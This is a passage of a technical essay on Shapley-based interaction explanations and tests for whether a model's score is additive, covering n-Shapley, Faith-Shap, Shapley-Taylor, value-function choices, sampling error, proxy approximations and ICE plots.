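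If the features are independent, none of them is constant, and scores can be any real number, every $n$-Shapley explanation has a twin of order $n$, which is a GAM of order $n$ with the same explanation. To construct it, each feature is given a curve that equals 1 at the applicant's value and averages to zero over the population. Each group $S$ of up to $n$ features then contributes the product of its members' curves, multiplied by $\Phi^n_S$. The twin is the sum of these products and the average prediction. A non-zero term for $n$ features shows that the model's order is at least $n$, but under these conditions no $n$-Shapley explanation shows that it is higher.

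The applicant may know an upper limit on the order of the model's interactions from another source. A boosted model whose trees have at most three levels of splits is a GAM of order 3, because each leaf depends on at most three features. An applicant who knows the model has this limit can conclude that an explanation of order 3 is the complete decomposition at that input.

### Other ways to assign larger interactions

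Game theorists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several rules for handling interactions that are too large for the explanation. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues leaves every term below the maximum order as it is in the decomposition and splits each larger interaction equally among its subgroups of the maximum size. At order 2, it gives $x_1x_2x_3$ main effects of 0 and divides its value of 6 into three pair terms of 2.

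*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the terms by weighted regression. For each group $S$ of known features, it compares $v(S)$ with the sum of the explanation's terms inside $S$, and it minimises the squared differences while requiring exact agreement for the empty and full groups. In the three-way example, the remaining groups have equal weight, and the result is −1 for each feature and 3 for each pair, the same as the 2-Shapley values.

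This explains the odd main effect of −1. With Faith-Shap's terms of −1 and 3, the estimated value is −1 when one feature is known and $-1-1+3=1$ when two are known. The true value is 0 in both cases, so each estimate is off by 1. The Shapley-Taylor terms give the correct value when one feature is known but are off by 2 when two are known. The sum of squared errors over the six groups is 6 for Faith-Shap and 12 for Shapley-Taylor.

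From four-way interactions on, all three methods differ:

| Only interaction in the model | 2-Shapley values: feature, pair | Faith-Shap: feature, pair | Shapley-Taylor: feature, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-way, worth 6 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| four-way, worth 60 | −15, 20 | −12, 18 | 0, 10 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for Shapley-Taylor with a model that adds 1 point for each of three features and $c$ points for all three together. Shapley-Taylor gives main effects of 1 and pair terms of $c/3$, which is what most people would expect. The 2-Shapley values have pair terms of $c/2$ and main effects of $1-c/6$. (The paper prints $1-c/3$, which doesn't follow from its definition.) If $c$ is above 6, these main effects are negative, although each feature adds a point on its own.

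Tsai and colleagues reply with a game for eleven people. One person working alone earns nothing, and a larger group earns 1 unit per member minus a penalty of $p$ for every pair in it. With $p=0.1$, Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the −0.1 that the penalty contributes, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. With $p=0.2$, the full group earns nothing, and Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair 0, although a group of five would earn 3 units.

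The first two people need each other to earn anything, while later pairs get in each other's way. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how much weight each situation receives, and I don't think this example shows that one sign is correct. It does show that a pairwise method can miss interactions altogether. With $p=0.1$, the 2-Shapley values are 0.5 for each person and 0 for each pair, as in a purely additive game. Faith-Shap gives non-zero pair terms, which would show that the game is not additive.

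All three methods agree when the order of the explanation is at least the order of the model. Each method gives a group its own term $f_S$ plus a weighted sum of the interactions larger than the explanation's maximum order, and the methods differ only in the weights. If the model has no larger interactions, this sum is zero and all three return the decomposition. At full order, this is true for every model. *shapiq* (2024) describes the choice of order as a trade-off between a simple explanation and an accurate one.

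### Which interaction?

All of these methods start from $v$, so their terms are relative to the value function. Theorem 7 of Bordt and von Luxburg shows how much freedom this leaves. Write a function in any way as a sum of terms $g_S$, each of which depends only on the features in $S$, and define

$$v(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}g_L(x_L).$$

This function satisfies the two conditions above, so it is a valid value function, and its decomposition consists of exactly the terms $g_S$. Every value function also determines a decomposition, so value functions and decompositions correspond one to one.

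We can use this to swap the explanations of the product and its twin. If we write the product as $1.5x_1+x_2+(x_1x_2-1.5x_1-x_2)$, with the part in brackets as the pair term, then at $(2,3)$ the product's main effects are 3 and 3 and its interaction is 0. If we write the sum $1.5x_1+x_2$ as one pair term with no main effects, its interaction at $(2,3)$ is 6.

Nobody would pick these value functions for a real explanation, but the common ones also disagree. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares the interventional and observational versions with a third, which replaces the values of unknown features with those of a fixed reference input. The table shows the results of all three for our two models at $(2,3)$, with jointly normal features that have mean 0 and variance 1. Each cell lists the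 two main effects followed by the interaction.

| Value function | Product $x_1x_2$ | Sum $1.5x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| interventional, independent features | 0, 0, 6 | 3, 3, 0 |
| interventional, correlation 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 6.5 | 3, 3, 0 |
| reference input $(1,1)$ | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5, 2, 0 |
| reference input $(2,0)$ | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| observational, correlation 0.5 | 1.5, 4, 0 | 4, 5.25, −3.25 |

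In the interventional and reference rows, the sum never has an interaction, so a non-zero interaction still shows that the model is not additive. For a reference input $(b_1,b_2)$, the product's interaction is $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$, which is zero if the reference and the applicant have the same value for either feature. Interventional SHAP with independent features has the same formula, with the population means in place of $b_1$ and $b_2$. The interaction at $(0,5)$ was zero because the first feature was at its mean. If both means in the background data are 1, the product's interaction at the same point is −4.

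The result is reversed in the observational row, where the additive model has an interaction and the product has none. Fumagalli and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation with four features, one of which was pure noise. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features, including the noise, had equally high main effects under the observational rule. Choosing a different interaction index doesn't fix this. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that Shapley-Taylor is guaranteed to give zero to a feature the function doesn't depend on with an interventional value function, but not with an observational one.

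An additive model can also have interactions under a causal value function. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected outcome after setting some features in a causal model, where changing one feature can affect others. Suppose a score adds points for seniority and for income, and seniority raises income. Setting seniority to a higher value then also raises expected income, unless income is set too. The two features therefore interact, even though the score is a plain sum.

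Researchers disagree about which value function is best in general. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management because it doesn't evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley attributions state which version they used. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank's model is additive also needs to know the version.

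## Experiments on trained models whose class is known

Most examples so far have been functions with known formulas. Training produces messier functions, and programs often only approximate their SHAP values. Researchers have therefore trained models of known classes and looked for signs of the class in the explanations.

### An additive model and a nearest-neighbour model

Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without interactions on California data from Folktables, a set of prediction tasks made from US census data. The task, Travel, was to predict from ten personal characteristics whether someone's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They ran KernelSHAP on the GAM's additive score. They then plotted the SHAP values for one feature, a code for the area where a person works, over the shape function that the GAM had learned for it. The SHAP values lie almost exactly on the curve, as the recovery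 theorem predicts. The curve is a series of steps, so a gradient would have been zero almost everywhere.

Additive models are an easy case for KernelSHAP, though. The program fits a sum with one term per feature to the values $v(S)$ of many groups of known features. For an additive model, those values already form such a sum, so the fit is perfect if the program uses enough groups. The match shows that the program works on a GAM, but not how accurate it is for models with interactions.

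In another Folktables task, Income, the model predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a nearest-neighbour classifier for this task, which bases its prediction on the 30 most similar people in the training data. In the dependence plot for age, the SHAP values scatter around a general trend. When they plotted the main effect of age from explanations of order 2, 4 and 10, the scatter shrank as the order rose.

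The table has only ten features, so the scatter at order 10 would be zero for any model. A clean curve at that order is therefore not evidence that the model is additive.

The plots at lower orders are more informative, because scatter doesn't have to shrink at every step. Going from order 1 to order 2 removes pair interactions from a feature's value and changes the feature's share of a three-way interaction from $\tfrac13$ to $-\tfrac16$, which is smaller in size. But its share of a ten-way interaction goes from $\tfrac1{10}$ to $-\tfrac25$, so a model with mostly ten-way interactions would have more scatter at order 2 than at order 1. The plot for age became less scattered, which suggests that age interacts mostly with one or two other features at a time.

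### The average degree of interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg also measure how much interaction a whole model contains. They take the terms $f_S$ of its interventional decomposition and compute

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{S}|S|\cdot|f_S(X_S)|\right]}{\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{S}|f_S(X_S)|\right]}.$$

This is the average order of the terms, with larger terms counting for more. The earlier model gives everyone 600 points and adds 80 for having both a permanent job and no debts. Half the population has a permanent job, half has no debts, and the two are independent, so the average score is 620.

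| Applicant | Main effect of job | Main effect of no debts | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both advantages | 20 | 20 | 20 | 680 |
| permanent job only | 20 | −20 | −20 | 600 |
| no debts only | −20 | 20 | −20 | 600 |
| neither | −20 | −20 | 20 | 600 |

Every term has size 20 for every applicant, so the average degree is

$$\frac{1\cdot20+1\cdot20+2\cdot20}{20+20+20}=\frac{80}{60}\approx1.33.$$

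This calculation leaves out the constant of 620. The printed formula sums over all groups of features, which could include the empty group, with order 0. Including it would make the result $80/680\approx0.12$, which would change if the bank added 100 points to every score. Without the constant, every additive model has a degree of exactly 1, and the product $x_1x_2$, with independent zero-mean features, has a degree of 2. Bordt and von Luxburg probably intended the constant to be left out.

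A degree above 1 shows that the model has interactions, but doesn't reveal their order. A model whose terms are, by size, five-sixths main effects and one-sixth three-way interactions also has a degree of 1.33.

The degree also depends on the scale of the output. The earlier logistic GAM, which adds 2 to the log-odds of approval for each advantage, has a degree of 1 on the log-odds scale but about 1.2 on the probability scale, almost as high as that of the model in the table. A comparison between classifiers is therefore fair only if their outputs are on comparable scales.

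Estimation errors can raise the degree too. A model with ten features has 1,023 terms, and only ten of them are main effects. If all the terms were errors of the same size, the degree would be about 5.

### Four classifiers on four datasets

Bordt and von Luxburg compared the average degree and accuracy of a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They used Travel, Income and two smaller datasets, German Credit and Iris. German Credit has 1,000 people, and they reduced its 20 features to 10. Iris has 150 flowers with four features each.

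The results appear in a plot, without a table of numbers. The GAM predicts fairly well compared with the other models, although a model with interactions is usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. The degree of interaction varies widely between classifiers, and more interaction doesn't always mean better predictions. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a very high degree of interaction but tends to be less accurate than the GAM.

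Of the four models, only the GAM has a correct degree that is known in advance, because it must be 1 on the model's additive scale. The plots for the other three can't be checked against a known answer. All four datasets also have at most ten features, few enough to compute $v$ for every group.

The nearest-neighbour classifier has so much interaction because it uses all the features together to decide which people in the training data are similar. The effect of a person's age therefore depends on their other features. In one person's explanation from the Travel data, the largest main effect is 0.25 and one of the pair terms is 0.068. Bordt and von Luxburg computed these terms by averaging over all 133,549 people in the training data, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. A pair term of that size is enough to show that the classifier's score is not additive.

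I agree with Bordt and von Luxburg that a nearest-neighbour classifier can be readable despite its interactions, but how readable it is depends on how many neighbours a user has to inspect. Cross-validation selected 80 neighbours for Travel, so a user has to read 80 rows of ten entries each to check one prediction. For Iris it selected one, so the user has to look at only one flower. The average degree doesn't reflect this difference.

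A simple additive model can also be misleading, even when its coefficients are easy to read. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they gradually made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model trained on the data began to give weight to irrelevant features, so its coefficients were a poor guide to what produced the outcome.

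### Blood pressure and age in a mortality model

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) trained a model of 7,000 boosted trees, each with at most three levels of splits, on health data from 9,932 Americans. The model predicts the risk of death over the following 20 years from 14 features. In the dependence plot for blood pressure, the dots spread vertically because people with the same blood pressure have different SHAP values for it. They traced this spread to age by colouring the dots by age, and saw that high blood pressure adds more risk for younger people.

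They then computed SHAP interaction values, which amount to an explanation of order 2. The plot of blood pressure's main effect has very little vertical spread, and the plot of the interaction values for blood pressure and age contains most of the original spread. They judged this from the plots and did not calculate a percentage.

This model is a GAM of order 3, so only three-way interactions could remain in the main effect, which would include a sixth of each with the sign reversed. The lack of spread in the main effect suggests that these interactions are small or largely cancel.

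Lundberg and colleagues later repeated the analysis on a larger version of the data, with 14,407 people and 79 features. Their model had 6,765 trees with up to four levels of splits. It again had a clear interaction between blood pressure and age, which they removed from the dependence plot and displayed separately. In a second model, for kidney disease, the spread in the blood-pressure plot appeared to come partly from blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function.

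Many people in the mortality data have a recorded blood pressure of exactly 180 mmHg, so interventional SHAP values would allow the strict test for additivity. But both studies describe TreeExplainer's default way of averaging, under which correlation between features can by itself make SHAP values differ among people with the same blood pressure.

Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so some of the apparent interaction could come from this correlation. I still expect much of it to remain, because the pattern is strong and the trees are deep enough to represent it.

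### Working backwards from explanations to the class

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the model's class and examined its explanations, whereas an applicant has an explanation and wants to know the class. To judge how reliable a guess is, the applicant would need to know how often additive and non-additive models produce explanations like theirs. These experiments didn't measure those frequencies, but some more recent ones compare explanations across several kinds of model.

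In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. For cases where all five models made the same prediction, the study compared how each pair ranked the features by SHAP value. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship) averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

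Explanations from a random pair of tree ensembles have a 75% chance of agreeing more closely than those from a random pair of a tree ensemble and a logistic regression. If the correlations followed bell curves, the best cutoff would identify the type of pair correctly about two-thirds of the time. Even this accuracy requires a second model of known class, trained on the same data, and an explanation of the same case from both models.

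It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and by default the two programs handle correlated features differently. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, but curved main effects could also cause it. If risk is high at both ends of a feature's range and low in the middle, that feature may get almost no credit in a linear model but a lot in trees. The comparison is between linear models and trees, and a GAM with curved shape functions might resemble the trees.

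In a follow-up experiment, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds produced rankings that agreed perfectly. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation in training explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost's default settings don't involve random sampling, so a new seed probably produced the same model. In a comparison that included neural networks, the rankings from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other, hardly more than their 0.51 with those from trees or linear models. Agreement between rankings would therefore be a poor way to recognise a neural network.

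Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, looked for patterns in large collections of SHAP explanations. They trained a decision tree, a boosted model and a neural network on each of three datasets, then drew maps that place similar explanations close together. The decision tree's explanations form many small clusters, which correspond to its leaves. The other two models' explanations form larger clusters or a continuous spread.

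The clusters reflect the model's class, but the predictions alone could reveal it, because a tree with 20 leaves can give at most 20 different scores. The clusters also don't show whether a model is additive, because a sum of a few single-split trees is additive and its explanations would form clusters too.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) reports the sharpest separation between model classes. González trained twelve kinds of model to predict which of 199 mutant protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response. The gene a fragment came from received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value in every model that gives each gene its own weight, but at most 3.7% in every tree-based model. On this dataset, the gene's share would be enough to tell the two groups apart.

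But González also shuffled the gene labels randomly among the fragments, and the shuffled labels received as large a share as the real ones. The dataset has 173 genes for 199 fragments, and González had given each gene its own yes/no column. The separation comes from how the models handle these columns, and it can't occur if a single number represents the gene. Someone who learned to recognise tree-based models by this sign would probably fail on another dataset.

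No study seems to have trained a program to identify a model's class from its explanations and reported the program's accuracy. The closest work, by Fabra-Boluda and colleagues, used predictions instead. They trained 275 models, one from each of 11 families on each of 25 datasets. For each model, they generated random inputs, recorded its predictions and trained a substitute from each family to imitate it. Simply choosing the family of the best imitator was correct about 31% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

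Results improved with a second model that learned to recognise each family from the whole pattern of similarities to the 11 substitutes. Its accuracy was 40.7% with predicted labels alone, 45.5% with predicted probabilities and 50.5% with both. Using both, it recognised 17 of the 25 neural networks but only 6 of the 25 discriminant-analysis models.

These figures don't measure how well the method would answer the applicant's question. For example, it often confused regularised linear models with logistic regression, but both are additive in their log-odds, so that mistake wouldn't matter to the applicant.

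## Simulations of estimation error in interaction terms

A non-zero pair term must be exact to prove that a model is not additive. Programs usually estimate the term from a sample, though, because each $v(S)$ is an average over a population. With a sample of $m$ people, estimating each average takes $m$ model runs.

An interaction of order $k$ is an alternating sum of $2^k$ such averages, so their errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical error is twice that of a single average for a pair term, 11 times for a seven-way term, and 32 times for a ten-way term.

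Computing time limits how much extra samples can reduce the error. Ten features form 1,024 groups. nshap, the Python package that accompanies the paper by Bordt and von Luxburg, computes $v$ for every group whatever the order of the explanation, so it is practical for up to about ten features. With all 133,549 people in the Travel data as background, one explanation takes about 137 million model runs. *SHAP Computation*, a set of course notes, gives the number of runs needed to explain $N$ inputs with $B$ background rows and $D$ features as $N\cdot B\cdot 2^D$. At a millisecond per run, explaining 100 inputs with 100 background rows and ten features takes about three hours.

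Refuting additivity alone can take far fewer averages. Computing one pair term $f_{ij}$ of the functional decomposition takes four, and computing all 45 pair terms for ten features takes 56.

### A checkerboard with a known answer

To test the estimates, Bordt and von Luxburg used a function whose interactions are known. It divides each feature's range into numbered intervals, like the rows and columns of a checkerboard. The output is 0 if the interval numbers of $k$ chosen features have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd.

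Suppose the data are uniform and each range has an even number of intervals. If at least one of the $k$ features is unknown, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so $v=\tfrac12$. The decomposition therefore has a constant of $\tfrac12$ and one $k$-way interaction of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, and every other term is zero.

Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the full decomposition for ten features, with 100 to 1,000,000 samples per average and five random datasets. Small samples produced lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. For the three-way board, these effects disappeared with enough samples, and the estimate became precise. For the seven-way board, the high-order interaction was reliably detectable, but a precise estimate would have taken impractically many samples. In their runs for every order from 2 to 10, estimation got gradually harder as the order increased.

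A short calculation suggests why. Each average with a feature missing has the same typical error as the share of heads in $m$ coin tosses, $1/(2\sqrt m)$. For this function, the errors of different averages are uncorrelated even if all the averages are computed from the same sample. With a million samples, the seven-way term combines 127 errors of 0.0005 each, for a typical error of 0.0056, or about 1% of its true size. But the seven features also form 126 smaller groups, and estimation error gives each of these a false term. The table shows the expected total size of the false terms, compared with a true interaction of 0.5.

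| Samples per average | Three-way board | Seven-way board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

To reach the same total error, the seven-way board needs about 2,000 times as many samples as the three-way board. Most of the false terms have three to five features, because there are many groups of that size. With 100,000 samples, these terms would also lower the estimated average degree of interaction for the seven-way board from its true value of 7 to about 5.4.

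### A nearest-neighbour model with too few samples

The checkerboard is an extreme case, since all of its variation comes from one high-order interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg also varied the sample size for the nearest-neighbour classifier that they had trained on the Travel data. They estimated one person's decomposition with 500, 5,000 and all 133,549 training examples. These are some of the terms:

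| Term | 500 | 5,000 | 133,549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest main effect | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.251 |
| a strong pair interaction | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| a weak pair interaction | −0.0060 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 |
| a three-way interaction | −0.027 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| the ten-way interaction | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | −0.0002 |

If we treat the training data as the population, the last column has no sampling error. With 500 samples, the main effects were already accurate, and so was the strong pair interaction of 0.068, which showed that this classifier was not additive. The three-way interaction was estimated to be more than three times too large.

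In a chart of the whole explanation, the smallest sample produced interactions of orders 4 and 5 that disappeared with more data. The chart for 5,000 samples looked almost the same as the one for the full data, although many of the small high-order terms were still inaccurate. The chart adds up many terms, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that these sums are more precise than the individual terms. So 5,000 samples may be enough to estimate how much interaction of each order a model has, but not to identify which features take part in a weak three-way interaction.

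### Can noise make an additive model look non-additive?

The nearest-neighbour model has real interactions, so the false terms didn't change the conclusion that it isn't additive. For an additive model, the conclusion depends on whether the program uses the same sample for every average.

According to nshap's *Documentation*, the package draws one background sample and keeps it for all evaluations of $v$. The estimated pair term is then an average, over the people $z$ in the sample, of

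$$f(x_i,x_j,z_{\text{rest}})-f(x_i,z_j,z_{\text{rest}})-f(z_i,x_j,z_{\text{rest}})+f(z_i,z_j,z_{\text{rest}}).$$

In an additive model, these four scores cancel for every person, so the estimate from a shared sample is exactly zero, even if the sample is one person. Any pair term larger than the computer's rounding error therefore proves that the model is not additive, though the estimated size of the interaction may be wrong.

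The result is very different if the program draws a new sample for each average. Suppose a points table has ten independent features that contribute equally to the spread of scores, and the scores have a standard deviation of 50 points. With 100 new people per average, the typical error is 9.5 points for the pair terms and 113 points for the ten-way term, more than twice the standard deviation of the scores, even though the true values are all zero. An applicant who received these estimates without error bars would conclude that the bank's model had many interactions.

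Repeating the calculation with new samples gives an estimated error bar. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two of the 45 pair terms will exceed two standard errors by chance, so the largest one needs a stricter threshold. A simpler check, from nshap, is to increase the number of samples and see whether the result changes. With four times as many samples, a false interaction should typically halve, while a real one should stay about the same.

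### Trees as a proxy

Recent approximation methods reduce computation by calculating $v$ for only some of the $2^d$ groups and fitting a simpler function, a proxy, to predict the rest. They do not remove noise in the averages themselves.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, ProxySHAP. It represents each sampled group as a row of 0s and 1s, trains boosted trees to predict $v$ from these rows, and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can then estimate the interactions in the residual, the difference between $v$ and the trees' predictions, and add them as a correction.

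In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, an earlier tree-based method, often by several orders of magnitude. The researchers could check the results by computing every group of features only when a problem had 25 or fewer features. They also estimated pair interactions for more than 1,000 features. For large tables, they explained tree models, whose exact interactions they could calculate from the trees.

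The correction removes the proxy's bias but adds noise. For interactions of order $k\ge2$ among $d$ features, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the residual estimate is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d^{\,k-1}}{\text{number of sampled groups}}.$$

With 20 features, the numerator is 20 for pairs, 400 for triples and 160,000 for five-way interactions. The ProxySHAP paper recommends the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled groups is much larger than the numerator. The proof assumes that the correction uses separate samples, but ProxySHAP reuses the groups it trained the trees on because this worked better in practice.

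Without the correction, the explanation can give a group of features a non-zero interaction only if all of them appear on one path from the root of a tree to a leaf. ProxySHAP uses XGBoost, which by default allows at most six splits per path. The uncorrected method would therefore estimate the seven-way interaction in the seven-way checkerboard as exactly zero.

Trees can also create interactions. After splitting on whether income is known, a tree estimates the effect of debts separately for each group. The two estimates will usually differ slightly even if the model that generated the data is additive, and this difference counts as an interaction between income and debts.

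Thies and colleagues also tried a linear proxy, in which the user chooses the interactions to include. If the user includes only single features, every model will look additive. If the user includes only single features and pairs, a three-way interaction will show up as something else. But a proxy with pairs has an advantage for testing additivity. Like KernelSHAP, it fits an additive model exactly if it uses enough groups and computes all averages from the same sample, so every pair gets a coefficient of zero.

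The benchmark could also favour a tree proxy, because many of its tabular models were themselves boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including neural networks.

### Tensor networks as a proxy

A tensor network represents a very large table of numbers as many small tables multiplied together. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit a tensor network to a model's behaviour near an input and calculate the interactions from the network. On datasets with eight to ten features, they needed about 250 model runs to fit a network that they could use for 100 neighbouring inputs.

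They measured accuracy by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the estimated and true lists of terms are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages for a neural network trained on diabetes data:

| Terms | Tensor network | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| single features | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| pairs | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| triples | 0.143 | 0.175 |

Neither method's triples are accurate enough to use. The scores for KernelSHAP-IQ are surprisingly low, since 1,000 evaluations could cover nearly all of the 1,024 groups that ten features can form. Some of its error may therefore come from a difference in how the two calculations define $v$, so the comparison may understate its accuracy.

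The fall in accuracy from single features to triples fits Heidari and colleagues' worst-case bound. If the fitted network estimates every $v(S)$ to within $\varepsilon$, an interaction of order $k$ can be wrong by as much as $2^k\varepsilon$. They also tested functions of 50 and 100 features, but measured only how well the network fitted the function and whether it found the relevant features, not the accuracy of its interactions.

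The method assumes that the fitted network can have a low rank, which limits how complicated the dependence between one set of features and the rest can be. A low rank still allows high-order interactions. The seven-way checkerboard needs a rank of only 2, the same as an additive model, because its $v$ is a constant plus one product. If the rank is too low for the function, estimates of higher-order terms can be the least accurate. In a test on a known function, a network of rank 3 explained 96% of the variance in the single-feature terms but only 74% in the triples. A network of rank 5 explained at least 99% of both.

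*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) adapts the idea to models of molecules and other graphs, where the features are nodes. On graphs of up to 20 nodes, the average similarity between its estimates and the exact values was above 0.99 for single nodes and between 0.96 and 0.97 for pairs. For triples, it rose from 0.48 to 0.91 when the sampling deliberately included groups that differ in linked nodes.

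The tensor network has the same links as the graph, so distant nodes can interact only through the nodes between them. This restriction is reasonable for many molecules, but an ordinary table of loan applicants has no such graph. Heidari and Rabusseau warn that estimates of higher-order interactions can be wrong even when the network predicts $v$ well.

None of these accuracy figures measures how often a method would mistake an additive model for a non-additive one. ProxySHAP's benchmark divides the squared error by the sum of the squared true interactions. In an additive model, the true pair terms are all zero, so both the relative error and the cosine similarity are undefined for them.

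To check for bias from the proxy, which more background samples wouldn't reveal, an auditor could train a GAM on the same data and run the same program on it, with the same settings and on the GAM's additive scale. Any interaction the program then reports is an error, and the sizes of these errors give a rough threshold for the model under investigation. The threshold is rough because the proxy may fit the GAM better or worse than it fits the other model.

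## Tests for additivity that use predictions directly

An interventional pair term is an average of many calculations, each of which combines four of the model's predictions. Anyone who can query the model can do one of these calculations without an explanation or background data.

### Four predictions

Choose two values of one feature, $a$ and $a'$, and two values of another, $b$ and $b'$, and hold every other feature fixed. The four combinations are the corners of a rectangle, and the four-point check is

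$$D=f(a,b)-f(a',b)-f(a,b')+f(a',b').$$

In an additive model, the shape functions cancel and $D$ is zero for every rectangle, so a single non-zero $D$ proves that the model is not additive. Conversely, if $D$ is zero for every rectangle, whichever two features vary and wherever the others are fixed, the model must be additive.

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a small table of predictions with an interaction:

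| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 100 | 120 |
| $x_1=2$ | 90 | 110 |
| $x_1=3$ | 70 | 130 |

Raising $x_2$ adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the last. Checking the first two rows gives $100-90-120+110=0$, and checking the first and last gives $100-70-120+130=40$. Someone who queried only the first two rows would miss the interaction.

The check has to use the output on which the model might be additive, such as log-odds, and allow for rounding. If a bank rounds scores to whole points, each score can be off by half a point, so $D$ can be as large as 2 even for a points table.

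A lender's decisions alone can show that its score isn't additive. Suppose the lender uses a fixed cutoff, approves applicants at two opposite corners of a rectangle, and refuses those at the other two. If the score were additive, both pairs of opposite corners would have the same total score. But the approved pair's total is at least twice the cutoff and the refused pair's total is less than twice the cutoff, so the score can't be additive. This argument also works for a logistic GAM, without converting probabilities to log-odds.

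Passing any finite number of checks proves much less, because an interaction could exist only in a small region that no query fell in. Passing many random checks is still evidence that violations are rare. If 1% of all rectangles violated additivity, 300 random checks would all pass only about 5% of the time.

The size of $D$ also measures how far a model is from additive. In *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions*, Bogdanov and Wang (2020) split the features into two independent blocks and vary each block as a unit. The root mean square of $D$ over random rectangles is then exactly twice the distance from the model to the nearest sum of one function per block. If $D$ is typically 4 points, the best such sum is typically off by 2 points.

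Another version of the check covers all the features at once. It takes two random inputs, swaps a random selection of their feature values, and compares the sum of the two predictions before and after the swap. In an additive model, the sum stays the same. Westover, Yu and Zheng (2024), in *New Direct Sum Tests*, studied this check for functions with two possible outputs, where addition is modulo 2. They proved that if a function passes with high enough probability, it agrees with an additive function on almost all inputs, however many features there are.

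For numerical scores and independent features, the functional decomposition gives a similar guarantee. An interaction can change the total only if the swap separates its features, which happens half the time for a pair and more often for larger groups. The root mean square change is therefore between 1.4 and 2 times the distance to the nearest additive model.

### One curve per person

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which amount to many four-point checks at once. An ICE plot has one curve for each of several people in the data, showing how the model's prediction changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

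If the feature doesn't interact with any other, the model is $g(x_j)$ plus a function of the remaining features. The curves then all have the shape of $g$ and differ only in height, so they are parallel. If two curves are not parallel, some rectangle between them has a non-zero $D$, and the model is not additive.

The average of these curves, called a partial dependence plot, can't show whether a model is additive. It is a one-feature curve for every model, and an additive model can always have the same one. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from

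$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbf 1[X_3\ge 0]+\text{noise},$$

where each feature is uniform between −1 and 1. The effect of $X_2$ has a slope of 5 when $X_3$ is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. In a boosted model trained on these data, the average curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

The same thing happened with data from 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or an antidepressant for depression. The average prediction was about the same for both treatments, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

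Parallel curves for one feature don't rule out interactions among the others. In the model $x_1+x_2x_3$, the curves for $x_1$ are parallel although $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact. A test for additivity must therefore check that the curves are parallel for every feature but one, which can be skipped because any interaction involves at least two features. Even then, the plots cover only the people and values queried. Vertical spread in a SHAP dependence plot is also a sign of an interaction, but seeing it requires people who happen to share a feature value, whereas an ICE plot gives everyone the same values.

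### The H-statistic

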